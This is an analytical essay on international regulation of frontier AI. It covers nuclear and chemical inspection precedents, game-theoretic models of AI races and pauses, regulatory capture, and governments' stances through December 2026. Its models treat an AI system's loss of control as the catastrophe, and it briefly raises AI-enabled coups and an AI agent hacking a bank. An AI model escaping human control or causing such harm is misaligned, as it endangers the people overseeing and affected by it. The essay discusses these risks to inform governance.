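In the 1980s, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections while secretly working to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked only the material that Iraq declared. They uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them much stronger powers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. An AI inspectorate would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start.

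Iraq also showed that accurate inspections don't help if a powerful government disbelieves them. In early March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

Inspectors found signs that North Korea was breaking nuclear rules, but the international response failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them examine two waste sites, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze part of the programme from 1994 to 2002, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. A delay of thirteen years would be far too long for AI, so states would need to agree on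 penalties before anyone broke the rules.

Iran's case supports using both informants and limits that allow time to respond. An exiled opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The 2015 agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. This is the same idea as Gan's response window, and an AI treaty could set its compute limits in the same way.

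Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The attacks damaged the programme, but in July Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which left outsiders knowing less about it.

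### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, with the last American weapons destroyed in July 2023. Its inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, under rules that let companies protect trade secrets. These visits are an encouraging precedent for AI, because data centres are also commercial sites with secrets. But an inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, whereas chemists can test a sample for a banned substance.

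Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member is known to have done so. A government that makes such a demand publicly accuses another of cheating, and may embarrass itself if inspectors find nothing. Random visits would avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of a separate UN investigation that year. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for a war crime. A state allied with a permanent member of the Security Council can be almost as safe from UN sanctions as the permanent member itself.

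The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were a stronger incentive. Its members stopped importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so countries that needed the trade had reason to join. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol. When Russia said it would miss a 1996 deadline, the other members limited its exports, and donors helped pay to close the factories that made the chemicals, which stopped production in 2000.

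An AI treaty could combine penalties and help by allowing chip sales only to members and giving poorer members access to compute. The main chip suppliers would have to join, since non-members could otherwise buy from them.

Scientists could also detect violations of the protocol by measuring gases in the air. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, began rising around 2012. Scientists reported the rise only in 2018, after measuring the gas at distant stations, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so an AI treaty would depend much more on the access that governments agree to give.

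## Whether a global regulator would reduce concentration or add to it

The arguments from racing and from concentrated power seem to support opposite policies. If developers cut back on safety because they have rivals, having fewer developers should make the world safer, whereas more developers should help if the problem is that too few people control the technology. A regulator that could stop anyone's project would itself hold a great deal of power.

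### How many developers

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example, where enmity is 0.5 and teams have capabilities between 0 and 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 83% if everyone knows every team's capability.

More teams lower the risk of disaster only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than skipping precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

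Gan also finds that more labs race harder. The table uses his baseline, and the row for a single lab follows from his formulas.

| Labs | Value a month must have before a lab accepts the delay | Share of compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may do less research when they have more rivals, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, at least up to the five that Gan tried.

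A single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the hazard it creates, so it chooses the same pace as three labs under a common rule. The racing argument therefore doesn't require fewer developers if a common rule binds them all. The racing argument conflicts with the concentration argument mainly when governments can't agree on such a rule and try to merge or close developers instead.

Another reason to prefer few developers applies even without a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, so each extra developer adds a chance of failure, as each extra host country did in the weakest-link example.

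In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off, like the states in Tan's model.

That critical number also determines whether limits on compute help. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each firm can also do more safety work. In that case, a cap on chips could make the race more dangerous. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. That might suit a government worried about accidents, but it would strengthen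 the few companies that critics of concentrated power already distrust.

### If every lab published at once

Gan identifies one policy that would slow the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would bear the full hazard of its own work. In the model, the labs then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

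Real open releases fall short of this because labs usually publish after a delay and keep some research to themselves. In Gan's baseline, a lab that kept its findings private for six months, and so got six months ahead, would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and describes many of its methods, but it doesn't publish its training data, so rivals can use its models more easily than they can reproduce the work behind them.

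Gan doesn't consider that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control, so the model leaves out deliberate misuse of published AI systems. A lab might also struggle to raise money for research it had to give away.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, defends openness as a way to limit concentrated power. He argues that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can hardly use the best systems built on that research, and that telecom companies could have closed the early internet in the same way. The comparison is a fair warning about control of a technology, but a flawed internet protocol was much less dangerous than a model that helps people attack hospitals.

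A regulator could require labs to publish their work immediately, but inspectors would have to check that no lab was holding back its best results. They would need much the same access to enforce a limit on the speed of development, and nobody could undo the publication of something that should have stayed private.

### Whom a licence protects

A licence that cost $20 million in tests and paperwork would take up 0.2% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in the outcome.

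David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made a similar charge after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if they wanted to, because they already were the frontier. He accused them of seeking a cartel and an approval process that would override product liability. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, and such an agreement could itself look like a cartel.

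In June 2026 Amodei had proposed binding rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American aviation is a useful test of the charge, because two agencies licensed it in different ways. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Congress began to remove these controls in 1978 and new airlines entered, although the FAA still had to certify that each was safe.

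A safety licence is therefore compatible with new competition, whereas a licence that lets officials judge whether the market needs another company is much more dangerous. But frontier AI resembles aircraft manufacturing more than running an airline. The FAA also certifies aircraft designs, and Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, though design costs would keep most newcomers out of that market even without regulation.

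The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposals for AI to a system in which drug companies write approval rules so onerous that no generic drug can reach the market. But in 1984 Congress made approval easier for generics by letting their makers rely on the original drug's trials if they could show that the copy was equivalent. Generics' share of American prescriptions has since risen from 19% to about 90%. A small AI developer could likewise reuse the test results of the model it builds on. Equivalence would be harder to show for models than for pills, though, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

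Exempting small developers is simpler. California applies its heaviest duties only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Most start-ups will never come near the compute threshold. The revenue test is riskier because a laboratory with no revenue can still raise billions of dollars from investors, so California applies lighter duties to developers that exceed only the compute threshold.

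Exemptions protect thousands of companies that don't threaten the leaders. A company that catches up will cross the exemption threshold and face the full cost of compliance just as it starts to compete with the leaders. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for a newcomer's first evaluation.

The form of the speed limit may matter more than the fees. If a rule limits every lab to the same share of compute for research, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A ceiling on the capability of the most advanced model lets the others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower likewise advances at full speed while the leader eventually waits. Such a ceiling would both slow the race and reduce the leader's advantage, though it would also put more developers at the frontier. Leading companies would find it less attractive, so whether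 they support it would be a useful test of their motives.

A company's support for regulation doesn't by itself show its motives. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors note that a company may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. A company that wanted to burden newcomers might ask for the same rules. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #191*, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that resembled another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker. If so, the greater worry may be that companies will weaken the rules that apply to them.

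### Capture by companies and states

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with billions at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who would each lose a little. A global AI regulator would be especially exposed to industry influence, because it would need to hire experts from the companies it inspects and might rely on those companies for information.

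Outside evaluators don't automatically solve this. Amodei's November proposals would let government agencies, or testers they license, examine models, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the independence of METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and says it takes no money from AI companies. The article says one of METR's funders is a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This is a reason to have several evaluators, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

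The article also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a hundred times the $10 million that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Paying an evaluator directly creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Bond issuers similarly paid the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

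The way a regulator assigns and pays evaluators can greatly affect how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and her colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this system if it had enough qualified evaluators, but there may currently be too few for random assignment to make much difference.

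Industry control would make the conflict worse. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* suggests a body like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it. Such a body might understand the technology well, but the public would have little reason to trust its judgement about the companies that fund it.

A powerful state can capture an international body too. In April 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. The US government accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said he was removed because he had tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he never got the job back.

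States can also misuse inspections. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. Inspectors at AI data centres would see much more valuable secrets, including some that could help their own countries' companies. This is an argument for the privacy-preserving checks described earlier, even if they are slower than reading a rival's code.

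### Lasting despotism

The worst possibility is that a global authority becomes a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), arguing that totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken when new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because freer countries were visibly doing better. A world government would leave no freer country for comparison.

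Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. His guess fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. The difference shows how much he thought having independent countries reduces the risk, though his numbers don't come from a model or a data set.

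In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom acknowledged that stronger surveillance and global governance could help a despotic regime take hold and survive. He weighed this against the disasters that the same measures might prevent, including wars between great powers. He didn't think the risk of abuse settled the question, because civilisation could also be destroyed if nobody had the power to protect it.

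Supporters of an inspectorate can reply that it would have no powerful AI or soldiers of its own. The IAEA couldn't even stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors. An AI inspectorate like it would leave the world with about as many independent countries as before, so Caplan's 25% estimate wouldn't apply.

The reply is persuasive for a body that counts chips and reports violations, but it weakens as the body gains power. A regulator that could switch off chips remotely could coerce a country without needing an army. The reply would fail completely for a joint laboratory with a monopoly, because the laboratory would own the most capable AI in the world. Whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that makes an AI-enabled coup easier, and no outside developer could offer a defence against one.

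An inspectorate's reach could also grow without anyone abusing its powers. As better algorithms let smaller sites train dangerous models, inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would have to watch universities and ordinary companies too. A treaty compatible with privacy at first might not stay that way unless safety research or better defences let governments raise the limits again.

### What the safeguards cost

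A narrow mandate gives a regulator fewer opportunities for abuse. For example, a treaty could cover only large training runs and forbid the regulator to control the content of AI models' outputs. But a narrow mandate might not cover a new danger, such as a swarm of agents that becomes dangerous because of the compute used to run it. The regulator would then have to wait for members to amend the treaty.

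States can make a regulator harder to abuse by splitting inspection, judgement and enforcement between separate bodies, but this also makes it easier to paralyse. Suppose a hostile government has a 20% chance of capturing each of three bodies, independently of the others. Its chance of controlling all three is only 0.8%. But if all three must agree before anyone stops a project, the government needs to capture only one to protect its own project, and its chance of capturing at least one is 49%. The split also slows decisions. If each body in turn needed two weeks, the process would use up about a quarter of the 5.7-month response window in Gan's example of a two-year-old pause.

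A global regulator's voting rules would also affect how concentrated power is. At the International Monetary Fund, members' votes are roughly proportional to their economic weight. Major decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16%, enough for a veto. Weighting votes by AI compute would concentrate power much more, because the United States could have a majority on its own.

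Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote to tighten controls needs a double majority, one of developing countries and one of developed countries. An AI treaty could require majorities of both the states that host frontier developers and all other states. This would protect countries without frontier developers from a deal between Washington and Beijing. But if the United States and China were the only hosts, a majority of the host group would require both of them, so each would have a veto. Decisions would be harder to block if more countries hosted developers.

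Judicial review protects companies and states from arbitrary orders, but it can be slow. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a sanctions list that froze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence against him. The EU's highest court struck down the European measure against him in 2008, and the UN removed him from its list only in 2012. An AI company would need a much faster court, with judges who could examine secret evidence. It would usually be safest to keep an emergency order in force while the court considers it, because judges can compensate a company for a wrongful delay but can't recall published weights. A regulator could still do a lot of damage through temporary orders.

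Under a sunset clause, a power ends unless members renew it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. If a limit on AI development had an end date, each side would have a reason to prepare to race as that date approached. Governments could reduce this risk by putting short deadlines on emergency powers and making inspections permanent.

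A regulator could publish its findings, votes and reasons so that outsiders could see whether it treated American and Chinese developers differently. Some details would have to stay secret. Even a general finding could affect the race, because rivals that learn they are close may cut back on safety, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found. Delaying publication would help, but it would also delay the discovery of abuse.

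### Ranking the designs

The ranks below are judgements, made on the assumption that the main AI powers join and inspections work reasonably well. A rank of 1 means the design slows the race most or, in the ranking for power, that it concentrates the least power.

| Design | Slows a race | Gathers power | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compute cap run by the United States and China | 1 | 5 | It stops frontier training, but two governments control everyone's access to compute |
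| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | 2 | 6 | It has no lawful rival, but one institution holds the most capable AI |
| Capability ceiling with international inspectors and national enforcement | 3 | 3 | It binds the leaders and lets followers catch up |
| International licensing authority | 4 | 4 | It can refuse a dangerous model, but safe models can still advance as fast as developers like |
| International certification of national regulators | 5 | 2 | It raises standards but sets no pace, and companies' secrets stay at home |
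| Overlapping institutions without binding powers | 6 | 1 | They share information but can't stop anyone |

The capability ceiling does better than the licensing authority on both counts. The licensing authority might still be worth its extra power because it could protect against accidents with models that are below the ceiling but unsafe. The two could also be combined, with national governments granting the licences.

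The joint laboratory's rank for slowing a race depends on every important country taking part. *Should there be just one western AGI project* concludes that combining Western projects would reduce racing between them but have an unclear effect on the race with China. A single project would have fewer sites to defend against theft, but it might convince Beijing that the United States was rushing to build superintelligence.

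The choice between the top rows and the middle ones depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a monopoly laboratory added a 2% chance of permanent despotism, and despotism was as bad as extinction. Someone who thought racing carried a 1% risk of extinction should then expect the laboratory to do more harm than good, even if it removed that risk completely. Someone who put the risk at 50% could reasonably accept the laboratory, but only if the capability ceiling, with much less power, couldn't remove most of the same danger.

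## Which governments would accept a global regulator

The ranking of designs assumed that the main AI powers would join. A government will join only if it expects to do better inside an agreement than outside it. That condition is hardest to meet when the agreement is to stop AI development.

### When a state gains by stopping

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each state gains by continuing development, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint from May 2026, tests this argument with a model of two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both.

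A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. Let *p* be a state's chance of winning, *s* its own safety level and *t* its rival's, where a pause counts as 1 and a race as 0.85. The state's expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. At the preprint's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives these payoffs:

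| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, the critics are right that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. At a cost of 4, each state does best to match the other, so a pause depends on each trusting the other to pause. At a cost of 10, pausing is better even if the rival races. The first change happens at a cost of about 1.6 and the second at about 8.9.

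When one state is ahead, the state behind is harder to persuade. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both choose the same policy. It will keep to a mutual pause if its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 0.4, but the laggard will do so only if its own loss would be at least 2.8, because racing while the leader pauses would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%.

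A smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value, evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has about the same effect.

The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, because it assumes one state still wins the prize safely after both pause. That makes a mutual pause worth 0.5 to each. Under a ban with no end date, neither would win the prize, and if each valued that outcome at zero, they would keep to the ban only if the loss from a catastrophe were greater than about 5.7. The model also leaves out cheating and retaliation, because the states choose only once.

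Governments act on the harm they perceive, and the preprint argues that this perceived harm is rising. Its evidence includes the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. But a government can set up an institute and still race to develop AI, and in 2025 the United States removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

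### Many members or strict rules

Another problem is that treaties seldom both attract many members and achieve a great deal, as Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

Suppose each of ten identical countries loses 2.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten took part, each would gain 7.5 overall, but only three will. With three members, each gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would gain nothing. With four members, each gains 1.5, but a country that left would gain 3 from the restraint of the remaining three.

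If a country instead gives up 8.5 by showing restraint, the same reasoning gives a treaty with nine members. Membership is nearly universal because there is so little to gain. Each member gains only 0.5, and even full participation would bring each country just 1.5.

The result holds only if outsiders can benefit from a treaty without following its rules. Members can change this by refusing to trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty's members did. Free-riding is also less of a problem for a limit on the pace of AI development, because at first only the United States and China would have to restrain themselves. It is more of a problem for rules that need dozens of countries, such as a ban on hosting unlicensed developers.

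### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and experts asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). In late November 2026, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a much weaker framework. Governments launched many initiatives in between, but these attracted members largely because they required little of them.

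The UN's bodies have the widest participation. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). According to the UN News Service, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The panel and the Dialogue are both on rung 1 of the ladder of authority because they share evidence and views but make no rules.

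The call that Finland and Norway published on 21 September comes closer to a regulator. Its 22 original signatories, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, represented 20 countries and the European Commission. The launch list published by Finland's president included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan or India. Global Issues reports that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

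The call asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution, though some reports make it sound stronger. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), for example, describes it as a call for binding oversight. Leaders from 31 countries held a follow-up meeting online in October. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states would next discuss possible international mechanisms.

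Singapore was just as careful. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states must "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He suggested AI may also need an institution with some of the functions of the ITU and the IAEA, which could mean anything from rung 2 to rung 4. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

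Three company heads, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A body on rung 3 could do all of this.

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, covers companies as well as states. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed at its launch.

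The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that voluntary promises had failed before. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can enter a market. That would add a penalty, but each government would have to write the requirement into law.

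The last big meeting of the year was the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that can't afford to apply them. His envoy, Gill, had already said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

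The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

### The United States

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He argues that such rules would destroy the technology's potential, which he called "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching (VOA reports both remarks). In the moratorium model's terms, he sees a large prize and little harm from a catastrophe, so racing is the rational choice.

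In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel has no power over anyone. A limit on frontier AI would also fall mainly on American companies, which have most of the compute, while many of the benefits would go to people abroad.

But the US administration is open to some forms of control. It has agreed to a dialogue with China, accepted voluntary promises from American companies and cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. In each case it kept the final decision. It may therefore be more willing to join a bilateral deal or a club that it leads than a body in which other countries could outvote it.

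Two company heads, Amodei and Hassabis, proposed such a club at the G7 summit in Évian in June. They urged leaders to back an American-led effort on shared rules, and Amodei's priorities included coordinated limits on chip exports to China, according to people familiar with the talks (Quartz, 2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme could give allies a strong incentive to adopt common safety rules, but it would not slow a race with China and might make one worse.

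American policy can also change with the president. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, but the Trump administration refused to sign a milder statement at a summit in Paris in February 2025. China signed both. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the voting senators to approve it, which is 67 if all of them vote. A president can make less formal agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them just as easily.

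### China

China presents itself as a supporter of global governance. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders.

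The Chinese state agency describes WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims would fit a forum on rung 1 or 2 and don't require any member to open a data centre to inspectors. China's enthusiasm for WAICO is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a regulator.

President Xi argued for cooperation at an AI conference in Shanghai the next day. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he wanted AI to remain under human control and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. He also opposed defining national security too broadly in AI, an apparent reference to American export controls. This position gives China more influence among poorer countries, whatever happens to safety rules.

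The moratorium model gives a reason to doubt that China would be easier to persuade than the United States. As the laggard, China gains more from racing while its rival pauses. Balakrishnan also pointed to history, saying that China links the "humiliation" that began in the nineteenth century to missing an industrial revolution, and has no intention of missing another. Beijing would see a pause that froze the American lead as missing another industrial revolution.

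China might accept a limit that let it catch up, such as a ceiling on the most advanced models, or a limit that came with access to better chips. The United States would find either hard to offer. Both governments would find inspections difficult, since each suspects the other would use them to spy.

### Europe, middle powers and small states

The European Commission signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and already has its own AI law to enforce. But Europe also wants American models. The National (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the G7 lunch in June that it was in the "mutual interest" of Americans and Europeans to use the best models safely. Five days earlier, the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, a decision Macron called "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity.

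This dependence gives European governments a reason to want international rules but also a reason not to press Washington too hard for them. They are also trying to become less dependent. Von der Leyen has estimated that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion in investment, and EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

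Other middle powers mostly want influence over the rules without slowing their own industries. Canada signed both calls and is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, its leading AI developer. Britain wants to make AI a priority of its 2027 G20 presidency and to advance international standards. Japan joined the Paris Call, but its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

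Kazakhstan signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and helped found WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country between the large powers has good reason to join every such group while membership carries no obligations. If both groups later imposed strict and conflicting rules, Kazakhstan would have to choose between them.

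Small states have the least to lose from limits on frontier developers, because they have no such developers of their own. In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted an off switch, which Barbados could seek in its contracts, but the country would find it hard to enforce a claim for damages alone. It could pass a law making the lab liable, but the company might have no assets on the island to seize. A treaty could oblige American courts to enforce a Barbadian judgment.

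Many of these governments care at least as much about getting access to AI as about restraining it. Participants at the summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build poorer countries' capacity. The hosts' declaration named no donors. A regulator that offered compute and training would appeal to these governments much more than one that only carried out inspections in California and Hangzhou.

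### What the public wants

Polls show wide support for caution. FLI found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. FLI campaigns for that policy, so independent confirmation matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* claims that a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the result, but that poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. It doesn't confirm support for FLI's policy, because a person can see AI as a threat and still want the United States to build superintelligence before China does.

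A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG is a better guide to opinion outside America. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. The question didn't mention drawbacks such as foreign inspectors or slower progress in medicine, and support for most policies falls when pollsters mention what people would give up.

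Public opinion is unlikely to stop a government from joining a regulator, but there is little evidence that it would force one to join. The useful question for pollsters is whether people in the United States and China would accept inspections of their own country's AI laboratories if the other country accepted them too.

### A regulator without Washington or Beijing

What a regulator could do depends heavily on which of the two joined.

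| AI powers that join | What the regulator could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Test models sold in members' markets, pass on incident reports, develop inspection methods | Models that companies use only internally, and the pace of development |
| The United States only | Inspect most frontier developers and most AI compute | Chinese developers, whose progress might lead Washington to withdraw |
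| China only | Inspect Chinese developers and test their open-weight models before release | Most frontier developers and most AI compute |
| Both | Limit the pace of nearly all frontier development | Secret government projects and new developers elsewhere |

The first row is closest to what the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call could build now. If they adopted Macron's idea, a developer that refused an independent test would lose access to all their markets at once. The EU can already exclude products from its own market, so countries such as Kenya and Moldova, whose markets are too small to influence a developer on their own, would gain the most. Members could also share the cost of testing.

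Such a body could do little about racing, because its members would have no right to inspect models that developers kept for their own research. The Netherlands signed the call and could in theory withhold ASML's machines from countries that refused inspections. But those machines contain American parts, and the Dutch rely on American military protection.

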